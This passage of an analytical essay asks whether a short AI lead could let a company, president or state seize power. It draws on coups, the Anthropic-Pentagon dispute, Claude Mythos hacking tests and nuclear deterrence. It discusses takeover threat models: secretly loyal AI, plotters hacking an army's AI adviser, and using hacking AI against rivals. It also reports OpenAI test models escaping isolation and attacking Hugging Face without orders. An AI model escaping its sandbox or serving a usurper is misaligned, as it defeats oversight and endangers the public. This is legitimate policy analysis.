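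Davidson told Filan that a tenth of an army can win in this way even if the rest prefers the government, because the other soldiers don't know how their colleagues feel and could get into trouble for asking. He thinks a similar minority of AI systems could be enough. If 10% were secretly loyal to the usurper and the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis, the 10% would win.

The inactive 90% could be at least as capable as the loyal 10%. But as in Hirshleifer's ratio formula, strength does not help a side that does not commit it. In this example, a rule that military AI must stay out of political disputes helps whoever moves first, even though it sounds like a sensible safeguard.

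Singh's theory may apply less well to established democracies, where soldiers are loyal. Seven of his eight detailed case studies come from Ghana, and the other is the failed Soviet coup of 1991. According to a review in Australian Outlook, he also found that coups were possibly more likely in poorer countries that were neither strongly democratic nor strongly authoritarian.

Orbach accepts Singh's theory in general but thinks it underrates the influence of ideology and civilians. In Tokyo in 1936, more than a thousand soldiers occupied much of the city centre, and some senior generals seemed sympathetic. The coup collapsed within days because the emperor, whom the army considered divine, ordered the generals to suppress it. In Turkey in 2016, plotters occupied a major television station and broadcast to the nation, much as Singh's theory recommends. President Erdoğan responded through an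 aide's iPhone, all the major opposition parties denounced the coup, and angry crowds surrounded the tanks.

These cases suggest how AI could help a government defeat a military coup. It could expose false announcements, reach soldiers through many channels and show them how many units were still loyal. This would have to happen within hours, so the government would need the systems ready beforehand. A court has no troops, but a quick ruling that the coup was illegal might have some of the effect of the emperor's order if soldiers expected each other to respect it.

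Soldiers would also have to trust what the AI told them. Forethought describes a scenario in which plotters hack the AI adviser that most of an army uses and have it tell everyone at once that the coup has already succeeded. If officers used advisers from several companies, some of them would probably hear that the claim was false. The plotters need everyone to believe the same thing, so even a somewhat weaker second adviser could seriously weaken the plot.

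### Slower takeovers by a head of state

In an executive coup, a head of state who legally came to power removes one check after another, for example by filling the courts with loyal judges. Davidson's main example is Venezuela, a fairly healthy democracy for decades that most observers considered authoritarian by 2020. Judges, officials and soldiers may never reach a single day when it becomes obvious that they should refuse to cooperate.

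The slower pace gives opponents time to use AI themselves. If a president uses AI to look for legal loopholes, opposition lawyers can use a similar AI to find the flaws in a decree within hours and prepare a lawsuit, and journalists can use one to trace connections between hundreds of new appointees. If both sides have similar AI, the improvements in their advice should largely cancel out. This is compatible with Davidson's argument that AI would give a president a big strategic advantage if opponents could not get similarly powerful systems.

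He also expects AI to become good at political strategy later than at programming. A computer can check at once whether a program works, while a political plan may take years to succeed or fail, often for unclear reasons. A lead on software tests may therefore be a poor guide to which AI gives better political advice.

Even if the opposition has equally capable AI, a president still has advantages. Governments seldom use many of their legal powers because they don't have enough staff. Forethought warns that cheap AI labour could let a leader enforce laws selectively against opponents and greatly expand surveillance. The same AI would help a legislature read more documents and question more witnesses, but a legislature cannot prosecute anyone or command the police. If most of its members support the president, they may not want to use AI against the president.

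In Gultasli's interview *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power*, Davidson suggests that technology and political crises may eventually move about ten times faster than they used to. A one-day delay in a government decision would then do as much harm as a ten-day delay does now. The faster pace is likely to hurt courts and legislatures most, because a court has to wait for someone to bring a case and a legislature has to assemble a majority, while a president can often act alone. Davidson would rather build AI into democratic institutions than give one leader more power to act quickly. AI systems could gather information and negotiate with each other within a day, and people would still make the final decisions.

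### Whether courts and legislatures have comparable AI

The American armed forces adopted advanced AI early. The Pentagon began using Claude in connection with military operations in 2024, according to a court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). By March 2025 it was using Claude Gov, a version for national security work, and in July it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports that people made the final decisions in that conflict.

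Congress and the courts seem to have moved more slowly. The House of Representatives banned its staff from using Microsoft's Copilot assistant in March 2024 and did not announce that it would offer it to them until September 2025. Two federal judges withdrew error-filled rulings in July 2025 and later told Senator Chuck Grassley that their staff had used AI in preparing them. In August 2025, Anthropic and the General Services Administration, a federal purchasing agency, announced an agreement to supply Claude Gov to all three branches of government. The agreement shows that courts and legislators could get a leading model, but not how many used it or whether it helped them check the executive.

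The branches of a government can have unequal AI even when AI companies have roughly equal systems. Two companies may be three months apart while a court uses tools that are a year old. At the current doubling time, a one-year delay means a tenfold gap in time horizons. An executive with early access to unreleased models would be even further ahead of the court.

Opponents may also get their AI through the people they are supposed to check. The General Services Administration belongs to the executive branch, so a president could tell it to cancel an AI agreement that judges and legislators had come to rely on. The courts and legislature could buy AI elsewhere, but replacing it in the middle of a constitutional crisis would take time.

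Buying directly from an AI company causes a different problem if the company wants power. 80,000 Hours describes a fictional company called Apex AI, whose models give a government council most of its advice. When the president wants to block a merger that would benefit Apex, the council's economic models predict disaster and the attempt to block it fails. Less advanced models cannot detect the bias, and most citizens who ask for a second opinion are using a weaker model from Apex or from the company it wants to merge with. In this story, several institutions have powerful AI, but few have an independent source of it.

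Even if AI helped a judge write a flawless judgment on the day a president broke the law, the judge would still need officials to carry it out.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The dispute that led the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk shows how companies, courts and the executive divide control over a state's AI. In late 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow all lawful uses of Claude. The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon said it had no interest in using AI for illegal mass surveillance or weapons that operate without human involvement, but it objected to a supplier setting such limits.

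In February 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over the department. He threatened to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk if it did not give way, or perhaps to use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology.

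Anthropic's veto was weaker than this suggests. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the restrictions existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or directly see how the Pentagon used Claude. Claude Gov includes a safeguard that scores each request's risk, but it cannot block requests, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. The company also has no back door into the Pentagon's copies, so its chief executive could not stop a president from misusing them. The chief executive also could not use them remotely to seize power, unless someone had built in a secret loyalty beforehand.

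Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on August 27 that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising it and had not given it a fair process first. She pointed out that the Pentagon kept negotiating with Anthropic after the ban, which is hard to explain if officials really considered the company a saboteur.

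On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled the opposite way on the other designation, two to one. The majority found that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority" under that law or the Constitution, as quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court probably will.

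The Pentagon has a reasonable case for concern. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that the California decision gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a crucial supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. The judges in Washington also worried that the technology was unpredictable. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that one of them, Neomi Rao, called it "a fundamental black box". But the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other black-box model, so this worry applies to Anthropic's competitors too.

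The dispute supports the view that a small lead does not let a company overpower a state. It is weaker evidence about a company secretly planning a coup, because Anthropic was openly negotiating over a contract.

The dispute offers less reassurance that a president could be stopped. Lin's judgment came exactly six months after Trump's order, and the appeals court had refused in April to suspend the designation while it considered the case. A usurper with a six-month lead might have taken power by then. The government also argued its case in court as usual, so the dispute does not show what would happen if a president ignored the final ruling.

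### How opponents could remain strong enough

Forethought's main answer to exclusive access is to share powerful AI with several independent groups. It recommends different rules for different abilities, since giving everyone help with weapons would create other dangers.

| Ability | Who should have it |
|---|---|
| Strategy and general advice | As many people as possible, or at least all political parties, auditors and several other groups |
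| Hacking | At first only people who protect critical systems, with several parties watching them |
| AI research | Employees and auditors, so that they can detect secret loyalties |
| Weapons development | Few people, with several government bodies overseeing them |

Courts and legislators would need access to a new model when the executive gets it, not months later when the public does. They would also need staff who knew how to use it and enough computing power to run many copies. A company that holds back a model to prevent misuse, as Anthropic is now doing, could still give it to judges, auditors and legislators from every party.

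Sharing access to AI could prevent some attempts to seize power. Forethought expects many potential usurpers to be opportunists who would act only if an easy chance to take power arose. A determined president might cancel the sharing arrangements, but other powerful people would then lose access and have a reason to resist.

Using several suppliers protects the army and the government against secret loyalties. If one company's systems were disloyal, the others' might detect or oppose them. Davidson told Filan that he knew of no arms manufacturer that had staged a coup. He attributed this to armies buying from several manufacturers, which would have to conspire together, and to the weapons being operated by trained soldiers who are committed to the law. AI could weaken both protections. Companies that look independent may all use the same leading model to design their products, so one secret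 loyalty or software flaw could affect all of them.

Having several suppliers can also make it easier for a president to misuse AI. Forethought hopes that contracts will restrain governments, because a government alone cannot rewrite a supplier's terms of service. The Pentagon could not rewrite Anthropic's terms, but it could threaten the company and turn to others with fewer conditions. Competition between suppliers therefore limits any one company's power over the state, but it also makes a company's refusal less effective. A law that imposed the same conditions on every supplier would prevent the government from avoiding them by switching companies, but the legislature would have to pass it while it was still independent enough to do so.

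Forethought also wants AI systems to refuse illegal orders, including orders to take part in a coup. But it is hard to decide what is illegal in a crisis, when each side claims the law supports it. An AI system asked in October 2026 whether the government had treated Anthropic lawfully would have found that one federal court said no, while another said yes about a closely related decision. AI systems also often lack the context a human officer would have, and someone could feed them false information. A president could use a strong AI adviser to search for a legal argument that the army's AI systems would accept but human soldiers would not take seriously.

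Refusal alone may not be enough either. If 90% of systems refused to help a usurper but did nothing else, Davidson's loyal 10% could still win. Forethought suggests that AI systems should also alert independent people when someone asks for help with a coup. Such a warning could reach courts, legislators and officers before the plotters announced their victory, when it would most change what soldiers expected. Alerting people would be less dangerous than letting military AI decide for itself whom to fight.

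Human refusal is still a strong protection while people do most of the work. Davidson told Gultasli that soldiers have a duty to refuse illegal orders. New rulers also need people to run the country after a coup. He mentioned a military government in Ghana that eventually handed back power because so much of society was unhappy with its rule.

Officials who refuse an order can rouse opposition to it even when they fail to stop it. In October 1973 President Nixon told his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general resigned, and so did his deputy, but the next official in line carried out the order. The resignations caused a public outcry that helped turn Congress against Nixon, who left office ten months later. If obedient AI had held those posts, there would have been no resignations to alarm Congress, even if every member had been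 using an equally good model.

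## Rival firms and the test case of hacking ability

The head of an AI company who wanted to seize power would have to deal with other AI companies as well as with courts and soldiers. Nobody is known to have tried this. The closest thing so far to a real test of whether a small lead is decisive came in spring 2026, when Anthropic briefly had much better hacking AI than its competitors. It announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7 but gave the model only to selected organisations, because it did not yet have safeguards that would reliably stop misuse.

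### What Mythos could do

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone break in or cause damage. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview found thousands of serious vulnerabilities within a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. Mythos also combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of a machine.

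The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests, including "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. Mythos completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos finished the simulation in 6 of 10 attempts and also solved a second one that no earlier model had solved.

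Nobody was defending these networks, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore could not say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended system. Even a small defending model had stopped Opus 4.6 completely in one of the contests that Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues ran.

It is also unclear how far ahead Mythos was at finding flaws. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen benchmarks, mostly of exploit writing, and puts Mythos about seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead of the trend. In May, 21 large organisations recorded 262% more serious flaws than the 2025 baseline, but Anthropic had offered up to $100 million of free use, so people were also searching much harder. In curl, a code library that other AI tools had already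 checked, Mythos found only one minor vulnerability.

This difference matters because an attacker has to find a flaw and write an exploit for it, while a defender only has to find the flaw and fix it. A competitor with somewhat older AI could therefore protect itself fairly well against a company whose lead was mostly in writing exploits.

### How long the lead lasted

OpenAI was close behind from the start. GPT-5.5, also released in April, finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, the same number as the first version of Mythos that AISI tested. By June 23, eleven weeks after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber was beating the newer Mythos 5 on key benchmarks, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026).

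Open-weight models took longer. In July, Moonshot's Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones once in 10 attempts. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, also had it try to exploit 41 known flaws in Chrome's software. It never ran code of its own choosing, while the best models did so for 20 of the 41 on average (*Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

The Chinese company Z.ai came closer in August with GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company delayed releasing the model's weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 12% of attempts and Mythos in 14%, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). So anyone could download a model nearly as good as Mythos on this measure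 less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos. On June 2, Anthropic had written in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it expected many other AI companies to have such models within 6 to 12 months.

AsiaOne reports, though, that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology put GLM-5.3 about four months behind the newest American models. GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 attack scenarios set by the security firm Irregular, while OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 in a similar test.

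At least one American company was therefore always several months ahead of the best open-weight models, but Anthropic did not clearly stay ahead of OpenAI for even three months. Anthropic's true lead may have been longer than these dates suggest, because it had used Mythos for some weeks before announcing it, or shorter, because competitors may have had unreleased models.

### Who got access and what they repaired

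Anthropic shared Mythos through Project Glasswing. The eleven launch partners included Apple, Amazon's cloud division, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, as well as Google and Microsoft, which build AI models themselves. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. In June, it added about 150 more in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare.

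Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities by May 22, according to the company's update on *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla fixed 271 in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 in an earlier version.

Repairs to open-source software, which volunteers often maintain, went much more slowly. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 75. A fix took two weeks on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down its reports. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier called the project "a fantastic PR move" and objected that Anthropic would not release the details needed to check its results.

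The backlog was still large after almost five months. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 26,153 findings, of which only about a tenth had reached a maintainer. Anthropic's public ledger listed 202 as fixed, although the company's dashboard showed 421. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude considered 91.5% serious and the maintainers only 51.3%.

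Anthropic had a list of more than 23,000 suspected flaws that it had not yet reported to maintainers, because people had to check them first. Many are probably minor or mistaken. Still, even with a careful disclosure process, one company held a list that an attacker would value.

### Attack and defence as both sides invest more

Whether better hacking AI helps attackers or defenders depends partly on how thoroughly both sides are already searching for vulnerabilities. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, models ground invasions and attacks on software using contest success functions like the ones Hirshleifer compared. In these models, growing investment by both sides favours the attacker when both start from a low level and the defender when both start from a high one.

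In a ground war, an army too small to cover its border leaves gaps. If both armies grow a little, the attacker can send more troops through those gaps. The gaps close once the defender has enough troops to cover the whole border.

The same thing can happen with software. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and an attacker and a defender each independently find a share *q* of them. If the defender fixes everything it finds, the attacker is left with 100*q*(1 − *q*) usable flaws. That is about 5 if each side finds 5% of the flaws, 25 if each finds half, and about 5 again if each finds 95%.

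If the defender fixes only a fraction *f* of what it finds, the number is 100*q*(1 − *fq*) instead. The table also shows what happens when only one side has the better AI.

| Attacker finds | Defender finds | Usable flaws if the defender fixes everything it finds | Usable flaws if it fixes one in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 5 | 5 |
| 50% | 50% | 25 | 48 |
| 95% | 95% | 5 | 86 |
| 95% | 5% | 90 | 95 |
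| 5% | 95% | Fewer than 1 | 5 |

If the defender repairs everything, having AI as good as the attacker's cuts the number of usable flaws from 90 to 5. If it repairs only one flaw in ten, equal AI makes almost no difference, because the attacker still has 86. Rivals with similar AI can therefore limit an attacker only if they can also repair their software quickly.

Mozilla, which fixed hundreds of flaws in a single release, is close to the column where the defender fixes everything. Much open-source software is closer to the last column, at least for now. Some organisations also take months to install fixes, and attackers can use a fix to find the flaw it repairs.

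The calculation probably underestimates defenders who use the same model as the attacker, since two copies tend to find the same flaws. It also treats the number of flaws as fixed, although programmers and their AI tools keep adding new ones. It leaves out attacks that need no software flaw, such as tricking an employee into giving away a password.

### What Anthropic could have done with it

If someone in charge at Anthropic had wanted to use Mythos to gain power in April 2026, they could have tried to steal competitors' models, sabotage their training runs or search officials' messages for blackmail material.

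A break-in at another AI company was certainly possible, since OpenAI's models carried one out in July without orders. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), OpenAI was testing several models with reduced safeguards in an environment it thought was isolated. The models obtained credentials, found a previously unknown flaw and reached the internal systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's investigation in August found that about 700 agents had joined the attack. A company that planned such an attack could have chosen its targets more carefully and prepared a way to hide it.

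An attack would have been hard to hide, though. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre had noted in March that attacks by AI models of the time were noisy and fairly easy to detect. OpenAI's attack became public within the month, and California sued the company over it in November, as the Los Angeles Times reported. Someone at Anthropic would also have had to keep the plan from colleagues who ran the model and could read its logs.

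Attackers with AI have also had limited success against real organisations. In 2025, a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state tricked an earlier Claude model into doing 80–90% of the hands-on work in attacks on about thirty organisations. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, only a few of the attacks succeeded, and the operators had to check the results because Claude sometimes made them up. Mythos would probably have done much better, but its targets would also have included companies with strong models and large security teams.

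Even a successful break-in would not have given Anthropic control of a country. A hacker can steal plans or shut down a power station, but to rule, they would also need officials and soldiers to obey them. Hacking would be most useful during a coup that already had some military support, when cutting communications for a few hours could keep loyal units from learning that others were resisting. Forethought also worries about an attacker who takes over an army's autonomous weapons. That danger will grow as armies automate, but in 2026 most soldiers are still human.

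The harm could still have been enormous. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on the software of most of its new partners could affect more than 100 million people. The company's head start may have been closer to a major strategic advantage than a decisive one.

### Who may defend themselves

People drew opposite lessons from Glasswing. Some think the head start helped defenders, because it gave the makers of important software time to find and fix flaws before attackers had similar tools. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives this view general support. It put the best open-weight models four to seven months behind the leaders in hacking, down from six to ten months for most of 2025, and treated the gap as time for defenders to prepare.

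On the other view, Glasswing let one private company decide who could defend themselves. Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 as a challenge to this arrangement. Baptista and Chen reported in August that Z.ai argued for giving open-source developers and small security teams advanced defensive tools too, instead of letting a few companies control them. Z.ai had a commercial reason to argue this, and its approach also helps attackers. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to bypass the model's safeguards in 64–100% of their simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, so they also had an interest in the matter.

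Both views are largely right. A fix to Firefox protects every judge, journalist and foreign official who installs it, including those who never had access to Mythos. But an organisation that wanted to use Mythos to check its private systems needed Anthropic's permission, and none of the launch partners was a court or a legislature.

In June, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to get a licence before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person, even one living in the United States. Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that access to leading AI is a privilege that the producing country can withdraw within days, even from its allies.

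The episode is further evidence that a lead in AI does not let a company overpower its government. But it also shows how a president could deprive other people of defensive tools that the executive's own agencies may keep. Gwern.net's *'Claude Mythos AI' directory* lists a report by Curi and Sabin that the National Security Agency was using Mythos even though the government had blacklisted Anthropic.

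### Secret weaknesses in cryptography

By December 2026, leading labs again knew about possible attacks that they were keeping from the public. Anthropic and OpenAI had told the US government about weaknesses they had found in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages secret and proves who sent them. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026), they said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. They also said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked both companies to pause this research and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, but their statement did not announce a pause.

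A serious weakness in a common form of encryption could be more useful to a usurper than thousands of ordinary software flaws. A company can often fix a flaw in its own program within weeks, but replacing a cryptographic standard takes years because banks, phone makers and governments all have to change their systems. Anyone who had recorded messages encrypted under the old standard could still read them after the change. A usurper who could forge digital signatures might also make a false order or a malicious software update look genuine. No public evidence suggests that the weaknesses the labs reported would allow any of this.

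Such knowledge is also hard to keep exclusive. At least two companies have some of it, though they have not said whether they found the same weaknesses. In November, Google DeepMind announced that its AI agents, with expert guidance, had found two weaknesses in an older form of RSA encryption within weeks. In September, Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition used an AI agent to break a record for factoring RSA numbers that had stood since 2020. Stephen Weis of Anthropic broke Lu's record 16 days later, according to PostQuantum.com. In December, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, because nobody can assume discoveries will stay within one country or a few labs.

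Telling the government lets it start protecting vulnerable systems, and the companies are no longer the only ones who know. But the NSA breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones. It now has knowledge that courts, opposition parties and allied governments may lack, so a measure that limits AI companies could add to a president's power.

### Holding competitors back without hacking

A leading company can also weaken its competitors legally, for example by buying chips they need. Woodward and Rogoyski note that AI chips and memory are already in short supply. Suppose a company owned a fifth of the world's AI chips and the total doubled in a year. If it bought half of the new chips, it would own 35% of the total. To own more than half of the total, it would have to buy over 80% of the new chips.

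Chipmakers would have good reason to refuse, because agreeing would leave them dependent on a single customer. The leader may also depend on the companies it wants to weaken. Anthropic uses SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 data centre and offered Mythos to its partners through Google's and Microsoft's cloud services, so all three companies could retaliate if Anthropic tried to shut them out.

Lobbying may work better, because a government can forbid what a competitor does. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned in August about open-weight models whose hacking skills are close to the best. The danger may be real, but a ban would also remove some of the cheapest competition. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI paid $12.50 per task for Claude Opus 4.5 and estimated a cost of $0.28 for DeepSeek's open-weight V4-Pro. When Amodei proposed in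 November to slow frontier development by law, President Trump's adviser David Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios.

A company cannot count on restrictions affecting only its competitors. When Anthropic announced Mythos in April, it argued that the United States and its allies must keep a "decisive lead" in AI. The hacking ability it described reportedly prompted the directive that took the company's own best models offline in June.

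The leader can also keep its best models to itself so that competitors cannot distil them. But it then gives up sales that could have paid for more chips, and secrecy did not keep Mythos ahead for long. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a leaked 2023 Google memo to argue that nothing fundamental stops one AI lab from overtaking another, and the record since April largely supports them.

Competitors also restrain a leading company only while they keep competing with it. In September, the Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower AI development. Agreeing to slow down could make everyone safer. But if the leading companies also agreed on who may use their strongest models, a court or small country they turned away would have to rely on open-weight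 models several months behind.

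## Other states, conventional forces and nuclear weapons

A usurper who overcame every opponent at home would still face other states, which have their own armies and, in some cases, nuclear weapons. A government that came to power legally could also try to use a lead in AI against foreign rivals. Most writing on this subject is about the United States and China.

### The Gulf War comparison

Leopold Aschenbrenner makes the strongest case that a short lead would be enough in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He starts with the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, at least as many troops, tanks and guns as the American-led coalition, and plenty of time to prepare its defences. The coalition had guided weapons, early stealth aircraft and tank sights that worked better at night and in dust storms, which he counts as a lead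 of 20 to 30 years. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

He then argues that superintelligence, his word for superhuman AI, could fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. At ten times the normal pace, a lead of two to three years would be worth 20 to 30 years of ordinary progress, which roughly matches his estimate that a lead of one to three years could be as decisive as the coalition's was. But a three-month lead would be worth only two and a half years. For a three-month lead to match the coalition's, progress would have to run at 80 to 120 times the normal pace.

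The claim that months could be enough therefore needs a separate argument. Aschenbrenner makes the claim only for a rapid intelligence explosion that produces superhuman AI within months. These systems might then win before anyone had built new tanks or aircraft, by hacking the enemy's forces to shut them down or by using small drone swarms to threaten to kill its leaders. So the claim depends on the jump in ability, and the Gulf War is no evidence that such a jump will happen. The claim also assumes that the losing side has no superhuman AI to defend it.

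Aschenbrenner does not think the United States will get such a lead automatically. He expects China to be able to build power stations and data centres faster, and to steal the most important algorithms or even a finished model. If China is also willing to take more risks, it might get through the intelligence explosion first.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two levels of superiority. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its opponents without removing their ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons, for example by suddenly destroying their critical infrastructure with a cyberweapon. A state with a "strategic monopoly" could also remove the nuclear threat, leaving other countries at its mercy. The paper compares a country that alone had superintelligence to the conquistadors who defeated the Aztecs. This comparison also assumes that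 the rival has no similar system.

### From better models to stronger armies

The political scientist Alex Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, doubts that AGI would leave even an enemy without AGI defenceless. Capable opponents avoid being predictable, so the best strategist in the world would still lose some of the time. Germany outwitted an equal when it conquered France in 1940, but French and British commanders could have cut off the attacking army if they had understood the plan sooner and sent forces to the Ardennes. Weisiger thinks an AGI might find the best gamble available, but that gamble could still fail. In terms of the contest models, he expects even a large edge in intelligence to have limited decisiveness.

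Weisiger considers hacking the most plausible exception. Yet Russia has had every reason to use its full hacking abilities against Ukraine and has not disabled the country. Many critical systems are also air-gapped, meaning they aren't connected to outside networks, and Weisiger sees no reliable way for an AI to cross an air gap. The Stuxnet worm did cross one to reach Iran's uranium plant at Natanz, probably on a USB stick, but it only damaged centrifuges, which is far less than disarming a country.

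On the battlefield, faster decisions would help drones overwhelm local defences. In the war in Ukraine, armies have responded quickly to drones with jamming equipment and nets. Weisiger adds that modern armies have so much firepower that the leader's machines would not survive long, so its factories' capacity to replace them would limit what its AI could achieve. He expects AGI to widen the gap between modern armies and outdated ones, but to bring smaller gains against an advanced army without AGI. A rival a few months behind would be harder still to beat, since its AI would be nearly as good as the leader's. His argument is weakest for weapons that nobody has thought of yet, and he accepts that their effects are impossible to predict.

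In *Engines of Power* (2023), Ding and Dafoe base their doubts about quick military dominance on the history of general-purpose technologies such as electricity. Such technologies change armies profoundly but slowly, and much of the benefit comes indirectly, through more productive industry. The countries with a strong industrial base in the new technology gain most, even if they did not invent it first. Ding and Dafoe do not assume that rivals lack the technology. If several countries have it, a lead of a few months matters less than how well each of them uses it. However, AI could itself do some of the engineering, planning and training that slowed earlier changes, so past delays may be a poor guide.

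Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, have treated decisive new weapons as one possibility among several. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, asked senators what the government would do if a company announced a model equivalent to a million programmers, each as good as the top 1% of humans. He put "wonder weapons" first on his list of problems, but said only that AGI "might" give the first country to have it a significant advantage through such a weapon (The Washington Times, 2025). In the programmer example, he did not specify what a rival has, though a country that could call on 900,000 programmers of the same quality would be in a very different position from one that had none.

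A later RAND report, *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues, 2026), looks at particular kinds of military competition, such as numbers against quality and hiding against finding. It advises the American armed forces to use AI for mass, deception, resilience against hacking, and a style of command that lets junior officers make decisions. A weaker country could follow much of this advice too, because decoys and large numbers of cheap weapons don't depend on having the best AI.

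CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), by Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security, takes it for granted that AGI is close or already exists and asks how it would affect the balance between the United States and China. Stokes argues that building AGI would not automatically bring dominance. A country would have to use it for specific valuable tasks, and do so more cheaply than by other means. He lists five ways in which AGI could shift power:

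- faster economic growth
- influence over what people around the world read and hear
- new military capabilities
- loss of control over AI
- political effects that follow from the other changes

Losing control of its AI would weaken the leader, so being first could even reduce a country's power. Stokes also describes four phases: both countries pursue AGI, one is about to get it, only one has it, and both have it. If the lead were a few months, the third phase would be very short. It might also be hard to tell when that phase had begun, because AGI may not arrive at a single observable moment.

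According to Lohn's report for CSET, a country that wants to win through AI has to develop it, deploy it, gain a specific advantage over its competitors and have a plan that turns this advantage into victory. Depending on the task, better AI can be decisive, useful, almost irrelevant or even harmful. Lohn sorts the possible plans into six kinds, including dominance, in which a country forces its will on a weaker one, and denial, in which it prevents an opponent from reaching its goals. He says the United States has mostly sought dominance in AI. Denial probably takes a much smaller lead than dominance. For example, AI that helps sink an invasion fleet can save a country without enabling it to rule anyone else.

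### Surviving a first strike

A country can use nuclear weapons even after its army has lost, as long as it has a second-strike capability, the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate with devastating force. In a March 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, explained that this limits a stronger country because disputes between nuclear powers depend less on who is stronger than on who will risk more. The United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times North Korea's economic strength, but they have rarely been able to make it give way on anything it considers important.

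To remove this threat, an attacker would have to destroy the other side's weapons, stop its leaders from ordering their use, or intercept the missiles in flight. Winter-Levy and Lalwani think AI will probably not make that possible, though they are much less sure this would hold in a very fast takeoff. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that a large lead could make it possible by the mid-2030s.

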